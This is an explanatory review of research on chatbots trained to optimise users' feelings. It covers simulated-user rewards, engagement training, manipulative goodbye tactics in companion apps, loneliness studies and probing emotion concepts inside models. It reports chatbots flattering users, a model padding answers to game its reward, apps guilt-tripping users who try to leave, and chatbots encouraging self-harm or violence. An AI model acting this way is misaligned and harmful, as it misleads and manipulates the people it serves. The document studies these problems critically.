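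The simulated users' hidden intentions fall into eight types. Some users want practical advice, some want a listener, and some want a critical analysis of what went wrong. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the user wants to hear that they were not at fault, and in 57 they want praise for what they did.

After each reply, the simulator writes down what the chatbot was trying to express, whether this fits the user's goal and hidden intention, what the user is thinking, and how the user feels about the reply. It then chooses a number between −10 and 10, which changes a mood score that runs from 0 to 100. The conversation ends when the mood reaches the top or bottom of the scale, or after a set number of turns. If e is the final mood, the reward is:

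r = e / 100

Suppose a user who wants praise starts with a mood of 50. The chatbot offers a plan, and the mood drops by 8. The chatbot then praises the user in its next two replies, and the mood rises by 10 and then by 9. The final mood is 61, and the reward is 0.61.

The script for each scenario specifies which kinds of reply will raise the user's mood and which will lower it. The chatbot therefore gets the most reward by working out what the user wants to hear and saying it. A good friend often does the same, but a user who wants to hear that they were not at fault will feel better if the chatbot agrees, even if they were at fault. A chatbot could learn to agree with these users and analyse other users' mistakes, much as the chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues learned to treat gameable users differently.

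### What the training changed

Wang, Ma and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters. They trained versions of it using two learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, with and without written reasoning before each reply. They tested these versions on 100 new scenarios with the same eight intentions, and on everyday chat. A dialogue counts as failed if the simulated user's final mood is below 10.

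| Version | Written reasoning | Mood, support | Failed, support | Mood, everyday chat | Failed, everyday chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 13.3 | 76% | 37.8 | 58% |
| PPO | No | 61.7 | 23% | 53.4 | 37% |
| PPO | Yes | 79.2 | 9% | 62.1 | 30% |
| GRPO | No | 68.3 | 10% | 49.2 | 40% |
| GRPO | Yes | 72.0 | 10% | 53.0 | 42% |

The best version gained 66 points in the support scenarios and 24 in everyday chat. In the support scenarios it came close to Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 82.4, but in everyday chat it was 21 points behind. Some of what it learned was probably specific to the kind of scenario used in training. Its scores on mathematics and following instructions fell by less than 2 points, and its programming score rose slightly.

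The replies also changed in strategy during training. As classified by DeepSeek-V3, praise and deep empathy became much more common, while advice stayed rare. The researchers interpret this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. They also checked whether the model was just writing more, and found that the best version was at first briefer than its counterpart without reasoning. This is good evidence against padding, but it doesn't rule out flattery, which would also increase praise, because the classification doesn't record whether the user deserved the praise.

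### With and without written reasoning

Written reasoning added 17.5 points under PPO but only 3.7 under GRPO. It also seemed to change what the PPO models were good at. When a language model graded their skills from 1 to 5, the version with reasoning scored 3.56 for depth of empathy and 3.44 for insight into the user's problem. The version without reasoning did best at suggesting solutions, with 3.77. Wang, Ma and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps a model infer what the user feels, and that a model without it compensates with practical suggestions.

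Some of the difference between the versions with and without reasoning may come from the wording of their instructions. The versions without reasoning were told to be brief and casual and to use interjections, while the others were told to consider emotionally intelligent strategies.

The reasoning also gives designers a written rationale for every reply, but the training reward didn't depend on whether that rationale was true. The reward was based on the simulated user's final mood, and it was zero if the reasoning was missing or in the wrong format. Designers should therefore be as careful with this text as with the scratchpads in the manipulation experiments.

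### Is the reward verifiable?

Researchers usually call a reward "verifiable" when a program can check an answer against something other than a grader's opinion, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running code to see whether it works. Wang, Ma and colleagues use the word because their simulator works out each change of mood in set steps, based on the persona, the goal and the conversation so far, and records those steps.

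The simulated user's mood score comes with stated reasons, so a designer can trace why it changed. If the score drops by 8, the designer might read that the user wanted praise and got a plan, whereas a thumbs-down from a real user comes with no reason. But the record doesn't show whether most people in that situation would have welcomed the plan. The stated reasons are also written by a language model and may not be what determined the score.

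Zhang and colleagues tried to validate the score with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about the quality of relationships, particularly in counselling. Ten chatbots talked to the simulated users. DeepSeek-V3, rather than a person, filled in the questionnaire by reading the thoughts it had written for the users and rating how well they matched 12 statements from the inventory. The correlation between these ratings and the users' final moods was 0.82. This shows that the moods the model gave the users are consistent with the thoughts it wrote for them, which is a necessary check but provides little evidence about real people. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.79 with ratings of the empathy in individual replies.

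The mood score may not distinguish support from flattery. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 31.8 on the support scenarios, and a version from spring 2025 scored 79.9, the highest on the original leaderboard. *RLVER* labels the newer version "0326", so it was probably the late-March model, which was reportedly already sycophantic. That model may also have been better at comforting people, but the score does not show how much of the rise came from better support and how much from flattery.

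### Changing the simulated user or the judge

DeepSeek-V3 simulated the user in both training and testing, so a habit that improved only DeepSeek-V3's simulated mood would have raised the test score as well as the training reward.

Wang, Ma and colleagues also tested a stricter version of the simulator, which revealed less about its feelings and responded well to 33 percent of supportive replies, compared with 52 percent for the usual version. The best model's score fell from 79.2 with the usual simulator to 59.6 with the stricter one. A model trained on the stricter simulator did worse than the original best model with both versions, scoring 66.4 with the usual one and 44.7 with the stricter one. The researchers think the stricter simulator gives too little positive feedback for a weak model to learn from.

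They also note that the usual simulator may respond well to general encouragement that doesn't address the user's goal. Easily pleased simulated users made training more effective but also rewarded generic reassurance.

Other researchers, using a different judge, found a much smaller improvement. In *PERM*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran the published RLVER model on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence in which language models grade the answers out of 100. It scored 61.8, compared with 60.1 for the original Qwen model and 61.6 for the best of eight runs of the original. These researchers were promoting a rival method, and points on the two scales are not equivalent. Still, most of RLVER's improvement seems to have depended on its own simulator and scenarios.

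The evaluations in *RLVER* all used language models as users or judges, so they do not show whether a person would feel better after talking to the trained model.

### Comparing replies to the same message

A user's final mood depends partly on things the chatbot cannot control. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, reduce this problem by comparing several replies to the same message. Their system, LUSTER, helps users complete practical tasks, such as finding a hotel. For each possible reply, a simulator predicts the user's next emotion, which counts as 1 if it is positive, 0 if neutral and −1 if negative. The reward, called the *emotion advantage*, is:

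advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation

Suppose a user is angry because every hotel is full. Three possible replies leave the user angry (−1), and a fourth calms the user to neutral (0). The average is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the calming reply gets a reward of 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If the reward were the user's emotion score, the calming reply would get zero. When all the replies have the same effect, the researchers discard them because the model can't learn anything from comparing them. GRPO makes a similar comparison, so the RLVER versions trained with it already had some of this benefit.

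Even when replies are compared, the system still has an incentive to claim falsely that a booking succeeded. LUSTER is also rewarded for completing the task, and a false claim would not earn that reward. Feng and colleagues report that their training improved task success and users' overall ratings of their experience, but had mixed effects on how accurately the system conveyed information. In conversations with people, the training mainly changed how the system corrected misunderstandings, asked for clarification and closed the conversation.

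### PERM's four judges

A chatbot that comforts people doesn't complete a task that can be checked, such as a booking, so PERM instead combines four scores from a language model, GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge. Its design follows a theory by the psychologist Godfrey Barrett-Lennard, who also created the relationship inventory, in which one person understands another's feelings and expresses that understanding, and the other person perceives it.

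The chatbot first writes an analysis of the user's situation and then a reply. One score rates whether the analysis identifies the user's feelings, their causes and the user's needs. Another rates how well the reply expresses this understanding, and a third estimates how the user would receive it. All three run from 0 to 1, and PERM combines them with a harmonic mean:

empathy = 3 / (1/understanding + 1/expression + 1/reception)

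Suppose a warm reply scores 0.9 for expression and 0.9 for reception, but only 0.2 for analysis because the chatbot misread the problem. The ordinary average is 0.67 and the harmonic mean is 0.42. With the harmonic mean, a chatbot cannot easily make up for poor understanding with warm words.

The fourth score represents a bystander, who judges whether the reply is clear, concise, accurate and free of flattery. PERM reduces the reward by half the amount by which the bystander's score falls short of 1. If the bystander gives the warm reply 0.6, the shortfall is 0.4 and the reward falls by 0.2, from 0.42 to 0.22.

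Wang, Zheng and colleagues removed each score in turn and retrained the model. The full version scored 66.6 on EQ-Bench3. It scored 62.3 without the score for understanding and 65.6 without the user's predicted reaction, so the predicted reaction contributed relatively little. Removing the bystander lowered the overall score to 64.9 but raised the score for warmth from 12.7 to 13.1 out of 20. The rise in warmth is small and comes from a single comparison, but it fits the researchers' explanation that, without the bystander, the model focuses too much on expressing empathy to please the judge.

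In the PERM study, 68 people also compared replies. On the EQ-Bench3 scenarios, they preferred PERM to a model trained with a general-purpose reward in 72 percent of comparisons of overall emotional intelligence. On more ordinary dialogues, the two models tied on empathy at 50 percent, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The paper's headline figure of a 70 percent preference therefore holds for only some of the comparisons. The study measured which reply people preferred, not how they felt after a conversation, and it did not include RLVER.

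### Padding an answer with emotion words

It is hard to predict which habits will raise a language-model judge's score. It is much easier in *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where the reward is an explicit formula. The model takes a video as input and lists words for the emotions of the person in it. It is not an affect-optimising system, because nobody reacts to it, but it learned to exploit its reward in a way the researchers could fully explain.

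The reward compares the model's words with those chosen by human annotators. It first merges synonyms and related emotions into groups, then combines two fractions: precision, the share of the model's groups that are right, and recall, the share of the annotators' groups that the model found. The combined score is:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the annotators chose "happy" and "surprised", and the model answers "joyful". Since "joyful" belongs with "happy", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and the score is 0.67. Adding "cheerful" and "delighted" leaves the score unchanged because they are in the same group. Adding "astonished" raises the score to 1, while adding "angry" lowers it to 0.5. Since a correct guess adds 0.33 and a wrong one subtracts 0.17, guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above one third. The model learned to give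 long lists full of redundant words, which the score does not penalise.

Lian and colleagues fixed this by reducing the reward for answers with more words than the annotators had used. One version multiplies the reward by the annotators' word count divided by the model's, so an eight-word answer would keep a quarter of the reward if the annotators had used two words. All three penalties they tried stopped the padding. The benchmark score fell from 68.4 to between 67.6 and 68.1, still well above the 62.5 of the earlier model trained without reinforcement learning. Padding had therefore added less than a point, and most of the improvement was real by the benchmark's standard.

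The researchers could explain the padding because they could read the rule, which did not penalise extra words. RLVER has no equivalent formula for how much praise raises a simulated user's mood. Designers would have to discover a habit of overpraising by experiment, for example by adding undeserved praise to otherwise identical replies and measuring how the score changes.

### Warmth and reliability

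*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) tests whether a warmer style makes a model less accurate. The researchers took 3,667 messages and replies from real chatbot conversations and rewrote the replies to be warmer while keeping the content. They then trained five models, from the small Llama-8B to GPT-4o, to imitate the new replies, rather than rewarding them for improving anyone's mood.

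The researchers then asked the original and warm models questions with checkable answers. The warm models had higher error rates on all four tests, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and disinformation, and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average rise was 7.4 points. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages.

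The gap in error rate between the warm models and the originals depended on what else the user wrote. In one analysis, it was 6.8 points on plain questions and 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. When the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm models had an error rate 11 points higher than the originals. They showed this sycophancy although nobody had rewarded them for agreeing.

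Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama-8B on one of them, and refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length left a gap of 7 points. The researchers also trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so the warm style, not the extra training, seems to have caused the problem. Simply instructing those two models to be warm also increased errors, though less consistently.

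*PERM* cites this study as evidence that chatbots often respond badly to people who disclose vulnerabilities, and treats better empathy training as the remedy. Its bystander score penalises inaccurate replies, but the researchers report no separate test of accuracy, so it is unclear whether the penalty is enough to prevent the errors that came with warmth.

RLVER's tests have the same gap. The warm models looked normal on mathematics, among other subjects, so the small change in RLVER's mathematics score is weak evidence that the model stayed reliable. A better test would give the published model factual questions together with a sad remark and a mistaken belief, and compare its errors with those of the original Qwen model.

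## Companion chatbots: engagement training and effects over months

RLVER's reward depended on a simulated user's mood at the end of one conversation. Companion chatbots, which play a friend, a partner or a fictional character, have real users who may talk to them daily for months. Their companies earn money from advertisements, subscriptions and in-app purchases, so they gain when people stay longer and come back more often.

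### Chai's engagement reward

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company Chai Research made its companion app more engaging. The chatbot was GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, which the researchers had trained further on novels because training on ordinary conversations made its replies bland. They then trained a much smaller *reward model* to estimate whether a user would find a given reply engaging.

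Paying people to rate replies would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers took three proxies from users' behaviour:

- *Continuation*: a reply counts as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages after it.
- *No retry*: a reply counts as engaging if the user did not press the button that requests a different one.
- *Stars*: a reply counts as engaging if the user gave it at least a chosen number of stars out of four.

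When K is 2, the last two replies in every conversation count as failures, even if the user stopped because a train had arrived. Continuing a conversation is also a weaker sign of how a user feels than a thumbs-up, since people keep talking out of curiosity, politeness or annoyance as well as pleasure. The star ratings were little help because 84 percent were four stars.

When a user sends a message, GPT-J writes four possible replies, the reward model scores each one, and the app shows only the highest-scoring reply. This method, called *best-of-N* selection, changes how the chatbot behaves towards users without changing its parameters. Choosing from 16 replies instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 14 percent. The researchers kept to four because choosing from 16 took more computing, and in another test a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3 percent.

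For thirty days, they compared three reward models with the same chatbot without one, giving each version its own group of new users:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| No retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The margins of error in the last column are about 4.5 points, so the second and third models may be equally good at bringing users back. The first model produced the longest conversations but was clearly worse than the third at bringing users back. Replies that prolong a conversation apparently don't always make users more likely to return the next month.

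In their abstract, Irvine and colleagues report gains in conversation length of up to 70 percent. The paper still has placeholders where some results should be, so its exact figures deserve some caution. They assume that people who stay are enjoying themselves, and did not measure whether users were better off.

### When users say goodbye

A chatbot's reply to "goodbye" is usually the last in the conversation. The continuation proxy therefore counts most polite farewells as failures and any reply that draws the user back in as a success. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how companion apps respond when users say goodbye.

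The researchers first checked how often people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, between 12 and 23 percent contained a farewell, and the share was above half among some of the longest conversations. They then tested six popular apps in 200 conversations each. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then sent a goodbye picked at random from a list, and two of the researchers classified the app's reply. The abstract refers to "real farewells", but the farewells in the app test came from a simulated user.

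The researchers found six tactics, and tried five of them on 1,161 adults. Each participant chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye, and received either a neutral farewell or one of the manipulative replies:

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Further messages in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 |
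| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you" | 21% | 0.93 |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 |
| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 |
| Restraint | Describing a grab at the user's arm | 13% | 1.59 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on as before | 3% | Not tested |
| Neutral farewell | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 0.23 |

The shares total more than 100 percent, presumably because some replies fit more than one category. PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59 percent of its replies, Talkie in 57 percent, Replika in 31 percent, Character.ai in 26.5 percent and Chai in 13.5 percent. Flourish, a wellness app, never did. The headline figure of 37 percent excludes Flourish; including it lowers the figure to 31 percent. The most common tactic is also the mildest, since friends often say "You're leaving already?" without manipulating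 anyone.

In the experiment, every tactic kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral farewell did. The paper reports up to 14 times more engagement, a figure that is large partly because the neutral farewell drew only a quarter of a message on average. The hint of something more to say made people curious, and several of the other tactics made them angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing, and in three quarters of these the person repeated that they were leaving.

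The experimenters told participants when to say goodbye and that they could then keep chatting. People who leave for their own reasons, such as having a bus to catch, might be harder to delay. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the curiosity hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it does not seem to need an established relationship.

In a final experiment, people read one of these replies from a fictional app and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average rating was 74 for restraint, 70 for emotional neglect, 46 for a neutral reply and 43 for the curiosity hook. A company that removed the replies its users complained about would therefore probably keep the curiosity hook, which was the most effective.

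### Training, instructions or imitation?

De Freitas and colleagues leave open how this behaviour arises, and the audit does not show that engagement rewards produce it. Engagement training is a plausible cause, because a reward model trained on whether users continue the conversation should learn to score a reply that draws 3.6 further messages higher than one that draws 0.23. However, Chai had published such a method, and it had the lowest rate of the five apps that used these tactics. Chai may have changed its system since 2023, and its own retention results were a reason not to reward continuation alone.

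Instructions could make chatbots protest when users leave, even without engagement training. On Character.ai, users write the characters, and one user may have asked for a jealous boyfriend. The researchers tested popular characters there and on two other apps, so users' choices may have favoured clingy ones. The chatbots may also be imitating fiction, since people in novels often protest when someone leaves, and Chai had trained its chatbot on novels. Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without protest, but it differs from the others in too many ways to identify the cause.

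A company could find out why its chatbot protests when users say goodbye by sending the same goodbyes to versions that differ in only one respect. If the protests disappear when the company removes the character's description, the description is responsible. If the model protests just as often without a description and before any engagement training, it probably learned to do so from human writing. If the rate rises after engagement training, the training contributed.

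Best-of-N selection allows a more direct test, which is to compare replies picked by the reward model with replies picked at random. Suppose one in ten of the replies the chatbot writes to a goodbye contains a hook. Choosing at random among four replies would show users a hook 10 percent of the time. If the reward model always scored replies with hooks highest, users would see a hook whenever at least one of the four replies contained one, which is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 percent of the time. In that case the hooks would come from imitation, and selection would more than triple how often users saw them. Irvine and colleagues say they released their models and data, so outsiders could try this test on the 2023 system.

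### Relief today, loneliness later?

A transcript shows when a chatbot tries to keep a user talking at the end of a conversation. But if the user gradually stops calling friends, that may not show in any single reply, so researchers have to follow people over time.

The short-term evidence is mostly favourable. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, which De Freitas co-wrote, reports experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a person and more than watching YouTube. Over a week of use, people felt less lonely after each session. Stanford Social Innovation Review notes that the relief occurred in people who were already lonelier. Fortune (2026) describes a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness, though this alone does not show that the chatbot caused the decline.

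The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a longer, four-week trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use (compulsive use with bad consequences).

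The paper's first version, from March 2025, reported that people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent by the end than those who used text, after controlling for time spent. The abstract of a revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects from any of the assigned conditions. The trial is therefore not good evidence that voice protects people or that personal topics harm them.

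The first version also reported that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier at the end, saw others less and depended on the chatbot more, even after allowing for their scores at the start. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so people who were getting lonelier may have talked to it more. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, far less than that of a devoted companion user.

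Across the trial, loneliness fell slightly, and so did time with other people. But every participant had a chatbot, so the researchers could not say what would have happened without one. Suppose loneliness would have fallen by 0.3 points anyway as winter ended, and the chatbot added 0.1. Participants' loneliness would still have fallen by 0.2, and the chatbot would appear to have reduced it.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a smaller experiment with a better comparison, compared people who talked to Replika over 21 days with people who played word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. This is evidence against companions being addictive for everyone, though three weeks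 may be too short for an attachment to develop.

The longest study, by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn in *Psychological Science* (summarised in Hedrih, 2026), followed adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months. People who felt more isolated at one survey tended to use chatbots more for company four months later, and people who used them more tended to feel more isolated four months after that. According to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, the researchers also asked about breakups, moves and other events that might explain both the isolation and the chatbot use. This makes it more likely that chatbot use contributes to isolation, but because people were not randomly assigned to use chatbots, something the researchers did not ask about could still be responsible.

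Other recent work suggests that the effects depend on the user. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with few social contacts who sought emotional support from companions. The study drew on more than 1,000 users of Character.AI, according to PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026). But *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which the link between companion use and higher well-being was strongest among very lonely people. Neither result shows whether companion use came before the difference in well-being. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* describes dependence and displacement of human contact as documented in some groups of users but not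 yet measured across the whole population.

### Conversations that went badly wrong

Averages can hide severe harm to a few people. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studies 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group, and some had appeared in news stories. One had died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

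A language model checked every message for 28 features. It agreed with the researchers' judgement on 78 percent of a sample of 560, though agreement was much lower for some features. Chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21 percent of their messages, and in 37.5 percent they told users that they or their ideas had great significance. Chatbots were about seven times as likely to express romantic interest soon after a user did. After a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long.

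That last figure is a correlation, and people in love with a chatbot would talk to it for longer anyway. Still, a reward model trained on whether users continue the conversation, like Chai's, would learn from such conversations to score declarations of love highly.

Moore and colleagues found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56 percent of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 10 percent. For 82 messages about violence towards others, the paper reports in two places that chatbots encouraged the violent thoughts in a third of cases, but in another place it gives the figure as 17 percent. The lower figure may be a slip, since 16.7 percent is also the share of cases in which chatbots discouraged violence.

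The paper also gives two figures for sycophancy, more than 70 percent and more than 80 percent of chatbot messages. Both include messages that merely summarise what the user said, which ordinary helpful chatbots do routinely. Without a comparison group of people who came to no harm, it is hard to tell how unusual these conversations were. The sample also cannot show how common such harm is. Ifländer and colleagues at one point describe the data as more than 391,000 conversations, but it contains 4,761 conversations from 19 people.

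### Harm that users may not recognise

In *Affective AI Safety*, Ifländer and colleagues distinguish harm from a single reply, harm that builds up over many turns, and long-term changes in what a person feels and expects from others. They argue that standard training and testing mostly address the first kind, because raters judge a chatbot's replies one at a time. A warm, agreeable reply may deserve its high rating even if a thousand such replies leave someone less able to tolerate disagreement from a friend. They therefore want evaluations that span many turns to detect cumulative effects, and measures of dependence and lost autonomy.

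*DelusionEval* (2026) uses long conversation histories from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and tests whether a chatbot that continues those conversations behaves in the same harmful ways. Current chatbots still do. The test is much more realistic than one with a single question, but like OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance, it scores the chatbot's replies and not what happens to a person who reads them for six months.

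Ifländer and colleagues also claim that long-term harm can make users less able to notice it. Emotions direct people's attention to what matters to them, so someone whose emotional responses have changed may not notice what they have lost. For example, a woman who once enjoyed evenings with friends may come to find them tiring compared with talking to her chatbot, and see nothing wrong with staying at home. If so, asking users whether they are happy with the product will not reveal the harm.

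The evidence supports only part of this claim. People can report the feelings involved. The heavier users in the MIT and OpenAI trial said they were lonelier and more dependent, and Folk and Dunn's participants said they felt isolated. They may not know what caused these feelings, but researchers can investigate that without their help. Participants in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* underestimated how much the chatbot would help them, so a user's failure to notice an effect doesn't show that the effect is bad.

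It is harder to test whether a person's standards have changed, so that she no longer minds what she would once have regretted. Ifländer and colleagues argue that this happens but do not measure it. If researchers treat complaints as evidence of harm and contentment as evidence of hidden harm, no user could count as unharmed and the claim would be impossible to refute. Researchers need tests whose results could count for or against it.

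### Evidence beyond asking users

*Later regret* is one candidate. Most of the people in Moore's sample came to see their conversations as harmful, which suggests that people can recognise harm afterwards. But users who don't regret their conversations do not join support groups, and a group or a journalist may influence how people remember events. Researchers would learn more by enrolling users early and asking all of them again a year later, including those who had stopped using the chatbot.

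Outside observers may notice changes that the user does not. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) draws on 185 reports, some of them second-hand. Friends can say whether someone still answers calls, though they may also disapprove of chatbot companions on principle. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) used written language instead, comparing the Reddit posts of nearly 2,000 Replika users over time. It found increasing signs of distress, according to HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. This evidence did not depend on users' opinions of Replika. However, people interviewed for the same project often said they had turned to a companion after grief or a breakup, according to Aalto University's article of the same title, and such events could also explain the distress.

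A *withdrawal period* would let people judge the chatbot after some time without it. Distress during the break would not be enough to show harm, because people also grieve for good friends. De Freitas and colleagues note that Replika's users grieved when the company removed erotic roleplay. Researchers would learn more from whether users contacted other people more during the break, and whether they wanted to go back after a month. Researchers could also record at the start what each person hopes will still be true in six months, such as seeing friends every week, and check it later. This would reveal a change in standards, although people sometimes change their minds for good reasons.

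All of these measures need a comparison group, ideally one chosen at random, to separate the chatbot's effects from those of everything else in people's lives. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a way to do this without denying anyone a chatbot. The researchers randomly varied how strongly the model sought a relationship with the user and followed people over 20 daily sessions.

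Companies already have much of what such a study requires. In its retention tests, Chai assigned at least 10,000 new users to each version of its chatbot and followed them for thirty days, but recorded only whether they came back, how long they talked and how often they asked for another reply. It could also ask the same groups how often they had seen friends that week, and ask again after six months, including people who had left the app. The answers would show whether the version that kept the most users also led them to see their friends less. They would be more useful than the retention rate to a regulator enforcing one of the new laws on companion chatbots.

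## Reading emotion concepts inside a language model

Following users for months can show that a chatbot harms some of them, but not what in the chatbot causes the harm. Researchers with access to a language model's parameters can look for the cause inside the model. The parameters are unlabelled, so researchers record the model's internal activity while it processes a message and search for patterns that correspond to a concept, such as sadness. This gives them evidence that doesn't depend on the model's written reasoning.

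### Finding a concept

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers for every token, its *activations*. To find the concept of happiness, researchers collect texts that express it and texts that don't, run both groups through the model, average the activations in each group and subtract:

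v = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it)

Here h is the list of activations for one text, and v is the *concept vector*, which points in the direction the activations move when the concept is present.

Suppose the model produced only two numbers for each text. Two happy texts give (4, 5) and (6, 7), with an average of (5, 6). Two neutral texts give (1, 3) and (3, 1), with an average of (2, 2). The concept vector is then (3, 4), and its length |v| is 5. To test it, researchers take texts they have not used and calculate how far each one lies in that direction:

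score = (h · v) / |v|

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. A new text with activations (5, 5) scores (15 + 20) / 5 = 7, and one with (2, 1) scores (6 + 4) / 5 = 2. The average happy text scored 7.8 and the average neutral text 2.8, so the first new text looks happy and the second looks neutral. A simple formula like this, which predicts something about a text from the model's activations, is called a *probe*.

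A successful probe can still mislead. If all the happy texts were about birthdays, the vector might detect cake. The probe may also recover only what the words give away without any help from the model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore compares each probe's score with two others. The floor is the best score possible from simple features of the input, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the whole input:

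share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor is 0.55 and the ceiling is 0.80, a probe that scores 0.60 has recovered a fifth of what the model could have added. If the floor were 0.10 and the ceiling stayed the same, a probe with that score would have recovered about 70 percent.

### Steering as a test of cause

Suppose a "sad user" vector scores highly just before most of a chatbot's flattering replies. The pattern it detects may cause the flattery, or sad messages may lead to flattery through some other mechanism while the vector only registers the sadness. Recording more conversations would not show which explanation is right, because the sad messages and the high scores would keep occurring together.

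*Steering* separates them by changing the activations while the message stays the same:

h′ = h + α·v / |v|

The number α sets how far the activations move, and a negative α moves them the opposite way. In the two-number example, α = 5 changes the neutral text's (2, 1) to (5, 5), which raises its score from 2 to 7. A vector used this way is called a *steering vector*. If adding it makes replies more flattering, and adding random vectors of the same length does not, then the direction can cause flattery.

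Steering shows what happens when researchers push a model's activations along a direction, perhaps further than any real message would, but the model may not rely on that direction in ordinary conversation. A useful second test is to remove the direction from the activations during such conversations. If the model still flatters the user, the flattery doesn't depend on that direction.

### How Anthropic made its emotion vectors

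The most detailed study of emotion concepts is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at Anthropic examined Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" to "desperate". For each emotion, they had the model write 1,200 short stories, 12 on each of 100 topics, in which a character experiences that emotion.

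The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent. From each emotion's average they subtracted the average across all the emotions, so the "happy" vector captures how happiness differs from other emotions rather than from the absence of emotion. They also found that unrelated features of a text could affect the scores. To reduce this effect, they identified the main ways activations vary across neutral texts and removed those from every vector.

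The researchers then tested the vectors on other kinds of text. Each vector activated most strongly on passages that expressed its emotion and on prompts that implied the emotion without naming it, such as a message from someone whose dog had died that morning. In a stricter test, they varied only the amount of Tylenol a user reported taking for back pain. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that activation of the "afraid" vector rose and that of the "calm" vector fell as the dose became dangerous. The emotional vocabulary stayed the same, so the vectors must reflect something about the message's meaning.

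In another version, the user feels "really great" after taking the pills and asks for more. The "terrified" vector was higher at 8,000 milligrams than at 1,000. Here the vector reflected the danger of the situation rather than the user's mood, so a company that used it to measure how its users feel would get the wrong answer.

### The user's emotion or the assistant's?

In many conversations the user's emotion and the tone of a suitable reply are similar, so a high score could reflect either. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the two should differ, including one where a user has cheerfully put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency. They compared the vectors at the end of the user's message with the vectors at the marker just before the assistant's reply.

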